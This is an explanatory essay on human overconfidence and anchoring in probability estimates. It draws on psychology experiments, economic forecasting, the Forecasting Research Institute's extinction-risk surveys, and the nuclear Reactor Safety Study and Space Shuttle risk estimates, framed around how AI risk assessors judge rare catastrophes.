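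Results differ between studies partly because experimenters ask the question in different ways. In one comparison, the surprise index was 34% when people named the ends of a range and 5% when they gave probabilities for values the experimenters had chosen. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) found that more confident people were, as one would expect, more surprised when they turned out to be wrong, except when confidence was measured by the width of a range. A narrow range may therefore reflect difficulty in producing ranges as well as conviction.

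In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues found only "scattered evidence" that people's ranges get worse as questions get harder. In a simulated factory, graduate students' 98% ranges missed 7% of outcomes one day ahead, 24% two days ahead and 32% three days ahead. Gordon Pitz asked for ranges that should have contained the truth a third of the time. They contained it 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. The ranges were too wide on the last topic, which was the most familiar, so even overprecision can reverse when people know a subject well.

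### Moore and Healy's quizzes

Two-option questions can't separate the forms of overconfidence. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is both overrating their performance and trusting a belief too much. Moore and Healy avoided this problem by asking people about their scores on whole quizzes.

The 82 participants each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard, in a mixed order. Before and after each quiz, they estimated the probability of each of the 11 possible scores, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate probabilities and for high quiz scores. The table gives the averages after participants had taken a quiz but before they saw the answers. Overplacement here is how far participants placed themselves above the other person, minus how far above they really were.

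| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

After a hard quiz, people overestimated their own scores but thought another participant had scored even higher. After an easy quiz, they underestimated their own scores but thought they had outscored the other participant.

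Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't require vanity or even irrationality. Before a quiz, people expected to score 5.36 on average. Taking the quiz gave them a rough idea of their own score and a rougher idea of everyone else's. A sensible person stays closer to their earlier expectation when the evidence is weaker.

In the model, a person's score is the average score on that quiz plus the person's own luck or skill. After the quiz, the person has an impression of their score that contains some error. Write vS for the variance of quiz averages, vL for the variance of luck and skill, and vE for the variance of the error. Bayes' rule then gives the weight that each estimate should put on the earlier expectation:

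weight for one's own score = vE ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

weight for another person's score = (vL + vE) ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

The second weight is larger because a person's own luck doesn't predict anyone else's. Suppose the variances are 6, 2 and 2, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, and a student expects a score of 5. The quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1. On average, the student will estimate their own score at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and another person's at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. They overestimate their own score by 0.8 points, yet place themselves 0.8 points below the other person, although their scores are equal. If everyone scores 9 instead, the estimates are 8.2 and 7.4, so the student underestimates their own score by 0.8 points and places themselves 0.8 points too high.

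Overestimation therefore grows with task difficulty, but overplacement does not. In the model, though, overestimation depends on whether the task is harder than people expected. A student who expected to score 1 on the hard quiz would have been right on average. By the same reasoning, a team that expects a new AI model to be hard to test need not overrate its own testing, but a team that expects the testing to be routine probably will if it proves difficult.

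The model makes no prediction about overprecision, but the experiment measured it. For each set of probabilities, Moore and Healy found the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. These ranges contained the actual score 73.1% of the time overall. The hit rate was 55.1% before the quiz, when people hadn't seen the questions, and 85.6% after it.

That comparison is direct evidence on whether ignorance makes overprecision worse, because the same people judged the same scores first with less information and then with more. Before a quiz, they could not know whether the average score would be nearly nine or less than one, so a good range had to cover most of the scale. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every round, even after participants had seen all three kinds of quiz. Their ranges were still somewhat informative, since people whose estimates of their own score were further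 off tended to give wider ranges.

### Random error and tricky questions

Some psychologists doubt that the hard-easy effect reveals much about how people think. One objection, associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, is that the choice of questions can exaggerate overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned about questions such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Associating a food with a country is usually a sensible way to guess where it comes from, but here it leads to the wrong answer. A quiz full of such questions will make sensible people look overconfident. The lowest accuracy in the 16 experiments, 43%, is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some of the questions were misleading. When experimenters draw questions at random from a subject that people know, overconfidence shrinks.

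Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a different objection in 1994. Random error alone produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even when people have a perfectly accurate inner sense of how likely they are to be right. If they are guessing, they should report 50% confidence. The scale starts at 50%, so random errors in turning their inner sense into a number can only raise it, and their average confidence is too high. If they know every answer, they should report 100%, so errors can only lower the number, and their average confidence is too low.

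In 2000, Peter Juslin and colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that random error and the selection of questions could together explain the overconfidence seen in experiments with general-knowledge questions. They wrote that the idea of a bias in people's thinking was "approaching the status of a dogma".

The objections don't explain away all the evidence. If experimenters sort questions into hard and easy using the same answers they then analyse, they will misclassify some by chance, which exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by building a hard test and an easy test from questions they had used before and giving them to two new groups of people. The effect was essentially the same. Slips alone also can't easily explain its size. Average confidence was at least 65% in all 16 experiments, so on tasks where people were guessing, slips would have had to add 15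 points or more on average. In 1992, Griffin and Tversky, who attributed overconfidence to neglect of the weight of evidence, showed that it persists when questions are selected fairly.

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, tested directly for a bias. They proposed that people settle on the more familiar option, build an explanation of why it is true and barely consider the alternative. In the usual procedure, participants choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. Sieck and colleagues had some participants choose an answer and then judge each option separately, as if it were the only one they had seen. If people already considered both options adequately, this step should not have affected their confidence. In two experiments, it reduced both confidence and overconfidence.

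The result is evidence that one-sided thinking contributes to overconfidence, but it doesn't prove that this is the main cause. Combining two separate judgements also averages out some random error, which could account for part of the improvement. The debate over bias and random error is mostly about two-option questions, where confidence can't go below 50%. Ranges have no such floor, so the version of the random-error account that depends on it can't explain why they are too narrow. The cause also matters less to people who have to act on a probability. A company's leaders who hear "90% sure" when the right figure is 75% are equally misled whether the error came from biased reasoning or from noise.

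### Professional forecasters and new events

Economic forecasters' questions are not chosen to be tricky, and the forecasters learn the answers. Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the United States has asked economists to forecast quantities such as growth and inflation, including by assigning probabilities to a set of ranges. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. The economists were overprecise, but a summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal* (2024) reports little sign that they were optimistic.

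*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, used a different method and found more mixed results. It compared the forecasters' squared errors with the variance they had stated, using surveys from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times the stated variance. If errors were normally distributed, 90% ranges would therefore contain the outcome about 59% to 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the forecasters if anything overstated their uncertainty. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they are compatible with good calibration at every horizon. For output growth, overconfidence at the longest horizons is statistically clear.

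This is some of the best evidence that overprecision grows as knowledge shrinks, because the profession, the survey and the quantities stay the same and only the distance into the future changes. It also shows underprecision where knowledge is good, as Pitz's ranges for the ages of famous people did.

Other experts do no better. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries allied or partnered with NATO. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or believing things that weren't true. Even physicists have published ranges that were too narrow, although they measure what they estimate. Morgan notes that the official range for the speed of light excluded the now accepted value for more than two decades.

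The COVID-19 pandemic was a new danger whose size later became known, so early forecasts of it can be checked. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) asked both groups for 75% ranges for four outcomes. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. Laypeople were less accurate and more overconfident, including those who were good with numbers. Deaths and infections were well above most of the experts' predictions, whereas in the 2014 Ebola outbreak experts had predicted too many. The misses weren't independent, since all four outcomes came from one pandemic, but the group that knew less was still more overconfident, as the thesis predicts.

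Novelty doesn't always have this effect. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The students were not experts and had no practice with probabilities, yet they were remarkably well calibrated, which Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain.

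### Risks with no known answer

In a quiz, a hard question is one that many people get wrong. Nobody can apply that definition to a question about how likely a new AI model is to help someone cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows the correct answer. An assessor may feel that the question is hard, but the experiments link overconfidence to actual difficulty, which only partly matches how hard a question feels.

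Gigerenzer's objection is less reassuring for new AI systems than for quizzes. If people look overconfident mainly when familiar cues mislead them, they should do well in settings they know. But cues from earlier AI systems may mislead people about a new one. For example, experience might suggest that a model which fails a task in testing will also fail it in use, and this could stop being true once users have better tools. Whether new systems mislead people in the way trick questions do is an empirical question that trivia experiments can't settle.

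Quizzes also can't test the very small probabilities that matter for severe risks, because checking whether someone's "1 in 10,000" events happen once in 10,000 times would take tens of thousands of questions. Even for ordinary probabilities, 100 questions may be too few. Lichtenstein and Phillips simulated a badly calibrated person who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. In their preliminary results, that person had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

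An organisation could still test its assessors on questions with known answers and trust the well-calibrated ones on the rest. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same approach to long-range forecasts, relying on people whose short-term forecasts have proved well calibrated. The post considers this partly unavoidable, since most forecasters get few independent chances to make long-term forecasts in a lifetime. The New York Fed's analysis of economists' forecasts shows how the approach can fail. A check of the economists' forecasts for the next few months would have found them slightly too cautious, and would not have revealed that their two-year growth forecasts were far too confident.

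## Laboratory experiments on anchoring and knowledge

Several teams of psychologists have tested whether ignorance strengthens anchoring by teaching some participants about a subject, teaching the rest something irrelevant and then showing everyone the same anchors. In most of these experiments, knowledge weakened anchoring. Results for working professionals are less consistent.

### The size of the effect

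Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 measurements of anchoring, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the typical spread of estimates within a group, with a slight correction for small samples. If estimates follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.825 means that the average person who saw the high anchor gave a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw the low one, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect.

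Unlike the anchoring index, g depends on how much people disagree. The hypothetical biologists' typical estimate was 22% after an anchor of 10% and 42% after an anchor of 60%, a difference of 20 points. If individual estimates in each group had a standard deviation of 24 points, g would be 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83. If the standard deviation were 12 points, g would be 1.67, although the anchoring index is 0.4 in both cases. A group whose members mostly agree can therefore appear strongly anchored when measured by g, even if the anchor moved their estimates no further than anyone else's.

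Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which inflates averages of this kind. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it. In an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, they reported that the corrections reduced the effect only slightly.

The average covers very different experiments, and about 94% of the variation in results reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Anchoring was weaker or absent when people happened to see a number without comparing it with anything, when the number measured something else (such as a length shown before a price estimate), and when the number was random. Anchoring was also weaker when people were paid for accuracy. The numbers that AI risk assessors see are usually neither random nor about something else, so they are the kind of anchor that had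 stronger effects.

Studies that pay participants may differ from other studies in many ways, so comparing them can mislead about the effect of payment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reduced this problem by varying many features within a single study of 1,968 people, whose plans were registered in advance. Anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind and when the anchors were more extreme, and weaker when the anchors were less informative. Payment made little or no difference, so the weaker anchoring in experiments that paid participants may have had other causes.

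### People who know more move less

Mussweiler and Strack ran some of the earliest direct tests of whether knowledge affects anchoring. They asked for estimates about an invented name, "Xiang Long". Some participants had reason to think it belonged to a person, while others didn't know whether it was a person, a place or something else. Those who knew the category were less influenced by the anchors. Across the studies in *Numeric judgments under uncertainty* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000), the less people knew about the target, the closer their estimates came to the anchor, even when they had some control over which anchor they considered. The difference seemed to depend on how plausible the anchors were to participants. This fits the adjustment account, because more numbers seem plausible to people who know less.

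*Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013) reports four studies of whether knowledge reduces anchoring. In the first, people who knew more showed less anchoring, whether the researchers measured knowledge by self-ratings or by an objective test. In the second, participants from the United States and India tended to be less anchored on questions about their own country than on questions about the other one. Each group was the more knowledgeable one for half the questions, so a general difference between Americans and Indians can't explain the result. In the third, the researchers found the same relationship when they compared each person's answers on different topics. In the fourth, they gave people relevant information, and anchoring decreased.

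The metastudy confirmed part of this with a much larger sample. People who thought they knew more about a subject were less influenced by anchors. *50 Years of Anchoring* had also listed knowledge among the factors that weakened the effect across published experiments, although the abstract of the final version does not mention it.

A self-rating could reflect confidence, education or effort as much as knowledge, so experiments that teach participants the relevant knowledge are stronger evidence. Mayer, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, trained some participants in a visual estimation task before showing them anchors. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people in total, trained participants showed less anchoring than untrained participants. As in the metastudy, more extreme anchors had stronger effects.

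These findings support the claim that ignorance makes anchoring worse. But the experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could teach participants something about the quantity they were estimating. An AI company can't train its staff this way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Knowing how large things are

Two of the *Knowledge matters* researchers later asked which kind of knowledge protects against anchoring. They used the psychologists Norman Brown and Robert Siegler's distinction between metric and mapping knowledge. Metric knowledge is knowing roughly how large the quantities in a field are, for example that most countries have between 1 million and 500 million people. Mapping knowledge is knowing how the items rank, for example that Germany has more people than Norway and fewer than the United States.

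In the first experiment, 52 psychology students spent two minutes studying 12 African countries. Half saw the countries' populations and half saw their capital cities. The students then estimated the populations of 12 countries, six of which had not been on their list. Before each estimate, they considered whether the population was above or below an anchor of either 2 million or 150 million, which the instructions described as random and arbitrary.

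The students who had seen populations were much less influenced by the anchors, equally so for unfamiliar countries and those they had studied. Their estimates for the unfamiliar countries were also closer to the true figures than the other group's, but they ranked those countries no better. Since metric knowledge, but not mapping knowledge, had carried over to new countries, their rough sense of size probably protected them.

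The second experiment, with 106 students, tested this by teaching each kind of knowledge to a separate group. One group saw 16 countries with their populations. A second saw the same names and figures in two separate lists, so they learned the range of populations but not which country each figure belonged to. A third saw the countries in order of population without any figures, and a fourth saw the capitals. The anchors were now 8 million and 70 million, which were harder to dismiss as absurd.

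| What the students studied | Metric knowledge | Mapping knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with their populations | Yes | Yes | Less anchoring |
| Names and populations in separate lists | Yes | No | Less anchoring |
| Countries in order of population, no figures | No | Yes | No protection |
| Countries with their capitals | No | No | No protection |

The students who could rank the countries were anchored about as strongly as those who had studied capitals. Those who had seen the unmatched population figures resisted anchoring as well as those who had seen everything. They rated their knowledge of typical populations no higher than the students who had seen no figures, so they had learned something useful without noticing it. Self-rated knowledge is therefore an unreliable guide to who is protected from anchoring.

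An experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec illustrates mapping knowledge on its own. Business students compared the last two digits of their social security numbers with what they would pay for various items. Students with higher digits offered more, but almost everyone offered more for a keyboard than for a mouse, so their prices were in a sensible order at an arbitrary level. Other researchers have since failed to find the anchoring effect in similar studies, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

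Experts on AI risk probably have more mapping knowledge than metric knowledge about the most serious harms. They can often say which of two models is more capable, or which of two attacks would be harder to carry out. They also know rough magnitudes where results are plentiful, such as typical model scores on a familiar test. But they have no list of true probabilities of AI catastrophes that would show whether these tend to be near 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

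A project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of rare and distant events, shows how little people agree about the size of AI risk. It brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

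If the results for African countries carry over, anchors should distort estimates of severe harm more than forecasts of test scores. Anchors should also distort the level of a company's risk estimates more than their order. A risk register could list ten dangers in the right order while every probability on it is ten times too low. That error might matter little when the company chooses which danger to work on first, but it could determine whether a model appears to meet a fixed threshold.

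### Judges, doctors and estate agents

Studies of professionals seem to contradict the results for taught knowledge. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1987 that a property's listing price influenced experienced estate agents about as much as it influenced students. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found that legal experts and non-experts were similarly anchored when deciding hypothetical criminal cases, even though the anchors were plainly irrelevant.

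Doctors are also prone to anchoring. In an experiment by Breyer, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues, 124 medical providers and trainees read scenarios that included an earlier assessment. Anchoring did not vary significantly between medical students and practising physicians, but participants relied more on the earlier assessment when it came from someone with greater expertise, which would usually be reasonable. This suggests that a senior colleague's first estimate at an AI company could strongly influence people at every level of experience.

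In a doctoral thesis, *The Anchoring Effect*, Townson (2019) went further and concluded that expertise makes anchoring worse. Townson combined 84 results and measured the anchoring in each by the correlation between anchor and estimate, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if it fully determines the estimate. The average correlation was 0.504 in 14 studies of experts and 0.378 in 50 studies of amateurs.

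This is weak evidence that expertise does harm. One study of doctors, with 191 participants and a correlation of 0.73, supplied about a quarter of the experts. Without it, the experts' average correlation would be about 0.43, so most of the gap depends on that study. Townson also left out Mussweiler and Strack's experiments of 2000, partly because the target of the estimates was ambiguous. One of those experiments also had an effect large enough to count as an outlier.

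Correlations have the same weakness as g, because they depend on how much people disagree. The two averages correspond to a g of about 1.17 for experts and 0.82 for amateurs. A 30% narrower spread in the experts' answers than in the amateurs' would produce this difference even if the anchors had moved both groups equally far. This is a realistic possibility, since Townson expected experts' answers to vary less than other people's.

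It is fairer to compare experts and amateurs within the same study. In Northcraft and Neale's two experiments, estate agents were at most slightly less influenced by anchors than students were. Townson's correlations are 0.60 and 0.52 for the agents and 0.64 and 0.60 for the students. In a study by Markku Kaustia and colleagues, finance professionals were clearly less influenced than amateurs, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.63.

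Other reviews leave it unclear whether expertise reduces anchoring. Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie reviewed 16 negotiation studies and concluded that experience reduces it, but Townson points out that the difference could be within sampling error. A later review of legal decisions, which Palo Alto University summarises, found large anchoring effects and signs of publication bias, but identified expertise only as a possible influence.

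The distinction between metric and mapping knowledge could explain why professional experience helps in some fields more than others. Finance professionals see market returns all the time and can learn what is typical. A judge in a hypothetical case has no correct sentence to compare a decision with. This explanation is speculative, because researchers who compare experts with amateurs have not measured which kind of knowledge the experts have. It also fits estate agents badly, since they see house prices every week but are still susceptible to anchoring. If the explanation is right, someone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is more like the judge.

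### Picking out people who resist anchors

In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) examined whether people who are naturally hard to anchor can be identified. An organisation might want to choose such people as assessors. The researchers gathered 41 studies with 9,825 participants, each of whom had answered at least two anchoring questions. If some people are generally more susceptible than others, those who follow one anchor closely should tend to follow the next one too. The average correlation between questions was about 0.13, well below the 0.3 that researchers usually want.

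The studies typically used six questions. With such low correlations between questions, a six-question test would have a reliability of about 0.46, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. Reaching 0.8 would take about 28 questions. Scores on most of the tests that seemed more reliable partly reflected a person's general tendency to give large numbers.

Low reliability also makes it hard to find personality traits or thinking styles that correlate with anchoring, because noise in the scores weakens any correlation. In three replications with 657 participants, Röseler (2024) found that anchoring was robust but found no evidence that it depended on how much people enjoy thinking, on mental load or on advance warning. The metastudy did find an effect of mental load. Low reliability is less of a problem for experiments that give one group more knowledge, because they compare group averages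 and don't need a precise score for each person.

### Time to adjust

If anchoring comes from adjustment that stops too soon, people under time pressure should give estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time pressure.

In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Some had two minutes for the task, while the others had as long as they liked. Anchoring was very strong, with estimates on average 1,567 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones, but it was not significantly stronger among people with limited time. They took about half as long as the others but did not report feeling more hurried, so the time limit may have been too mild. Two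 other studies used unusual answer formats to speed people up, but anchoring largely disappeared in them, so they can't show whether time pressure affects it.

Röseler and colleagues propose discarding the current version of the theory, although the metastudy's results fitted an adjustment account better than some of its rivals. They also doubt that the experiment by Lieder and colleagues, in which people relied more on a starting number when time was costly, measured anchoring in the usual sense. The disagreement matters more for predictions about deadlines than for predictions about knowledge, because people who know less would also move further toward the anchor if they averaged it with their own belief, without adjusting step by step.

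### Extinction at 1 in 20 or 1 in 15 million

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. As a side project, the institute also surveyed the public, and this survey included an experiment on how people put numbers on AI risk. Williams, who co-wrote a post about the tournament with the institute, describes the respondents as college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

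The 912 respondents first estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then estimated the extinction risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in a value for X.

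| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage, without examples | As "1 in X", after ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The later answers implied that extinction was less likely than a given baby growing up to be president. The earlier percentages had looked reasonable because they were between the medians of the superforecasters (1% for any cause and 0.38% for AI) and the experts (6% and 3%).

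Anchoring is an obvious explanation, since people had just read several very small numbers. The percentage question may also have anchored people, because they mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. When the institute repeated the exercise without the smallest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number available.

But choosing the lowest number is different from being pulled part of the way towards an anchor. Karger suggests that these respondents may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. They had an opinion about how extinction ranks against other unlikely events, and took the number from the list. In Brown and Siegler's terms, they had a mapping belief but no metric knowledge. The examples, which were about lightning and elections, gave them a better sense of what small probabilities mean but no information about how likely extinction is.

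The answer format could also have affected the estimates without any anchoring. To express a chance of 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a respondent must write 0.0000033%. Few people would think of doing so, whereas entering a large number for X in "1 in X" takes no special effort. Some people also seem to use percentages to express an attitude. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic that AI would not cause human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. And because the same people had already answered once, seeing the question again with examples could have led them to think their first answers were too high.

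The survey changed the answer format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. A better test would have four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and within each format one group would see examples of very small probabilities while the other saw everyday ones, such as the roll of a die. If the very small probabilities lowered estimates equally in both formats, anchoring would be a more likely cause, although the examples could still work by teaching people about small probabilities. If people gave lower estimates in odds regardless of which examples they saw, much of the change would come from the format.

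Without such a test, the experiment is strong evidence that the public's extinction estimates depend on how the question is asked, but only suggestive evidence of anchoring. It also doesn't show which set of answers is closer to the truth, since the examples could have either corrected percentages that were far too high or introduced an error.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of its staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If the experts' estimates fell by only a third as many powers of ten as the public's, their 3% for extinction caused by AI would become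 about 1 in 2,800.

The tournament gives some sign that people with settled views don't easily move toward other people's estimates. Participants spent months reading each other's forecasts and had a cash incentive to argue well. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, but the superforecasters' estimate also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, away from the experts'. Karger warns against drawing strong conclusions from the experts' change, because news about AI during those months could also have caused it.

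People who resist new numbers in a debate may still be anchored on older ones. Karger remembers arguments in which an expert took a forecast from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. An expert who adopts a published estimate before a tournament begins may defend it firmly throughout, and readers can't tell from the final forecast how much of it came from that estimate.

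## Risk estimates in nuclear power, spaceflight and energy

Some estimates for older technologies can be compared with what happened later, which isn't yet possible for estimates of extinction risk. The experts who assessed nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and solar panels when these were new had limited experience to go on.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US government estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be, but analysts at the time didn't think they could estimate how likely one was. Some 15 years later, officials proposed calculating the probability. One of them, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

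The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt from those of smaller events, because commercial light-water reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a melt. It used event trees, which follow a failure forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that the Reactor Safety Study set its bounds by a procedure known to cause overconfidence. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that the study used a method in which experts give a single estimate first and then a range. In his example, an invented expert is asked how strong a radio signal would detonate a certain explosive. The expert says about 4,000 terawatts and, when pressed for a 98% range, gives 500 to 80,000 terawatts.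 The first number is likely to act as an anchor and make the range too narrow.

The mechanism has some experimental support. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked people for 50% or 90% ranges and concluded that the participants anchored on a starting value. But someone asked only for a range will probably think of a best guess anyway, so changing the order of the questions would not necessarily widen the range.

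*Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975) describes a different procedure for the study's component data. The team gathered failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts from industry, the military, NASA and existing reactors. They then chose a range that covered about 90% of the data points, and people with reliability and reactor experience decided how much weight to give each source. The top of a range was usually 10 to 100 times the bottom. The team also used subjective probabilities for many steps that lacked data, and may have asked for a value first in those cases. Still, the study is weaker evidence of anchoring than Yudkowsky's example suggests.

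Fitting ranges to published figures can cause overconfidence without any anchoring, because the sources may all be wrong for the same reason. If every figure comes from pumps in normal use, the differences between them are a poor guide to how pumps behave during a reactor accident.

A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small. The study had claimed to be accurate to within a factor of 5. If that was a 90% range and the right factor was 25, which is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, the stated range had only about a 59% chance of containing the true value. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*,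 a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, probably agreed about the uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. Their most striking example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. Each rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The team treated these figures as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean:

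√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind" and called the lower bound absurd. That bound pulled the estimate down much as an anchor would, but through a formula rather than intuition. They preferred an analysis based on experience. In 659 reactor-years of operation, one reactor's shutdown system had been found inoperable during a test, which implied a failure rate four to five times the study's estimate for the whole system.

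Fault trees can also leave out causes of failure. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Some saw a version without the branches for starting problems, ignition problems and mischief. These students should have raised the share for "all other problems" from 7.8% to 46.8%, but they only doubled it. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Lewis and colleagues had a similar worry about the reactor study, which had concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the overall risk.

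According to the campaign group WISE International, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced after the review that it no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable. In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which implied about a 3% chance of a melt in 660 reactor-years. At the top of the study's range, the chance was about 15%, so one accident doesn't prove the range wrong.

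The accident involved operator errors and a small loss of coolant, both of which the study had named as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had already praised its ranking of accident types and complained that regulators were neglecting it. The team seems to have had good mapping knowledge but poor metric knowledge, meaning that they knew which accidents to worry about better than they knew how often to expect them.

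### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

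NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two (about one in 68), Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. Two losses are too few to measure the risk precisely, and the 95% range runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, but management's figure of 1 in 100,000 is far below that range.

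NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two solid rockets, which doubled the risk per flight. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

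Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied as widely:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

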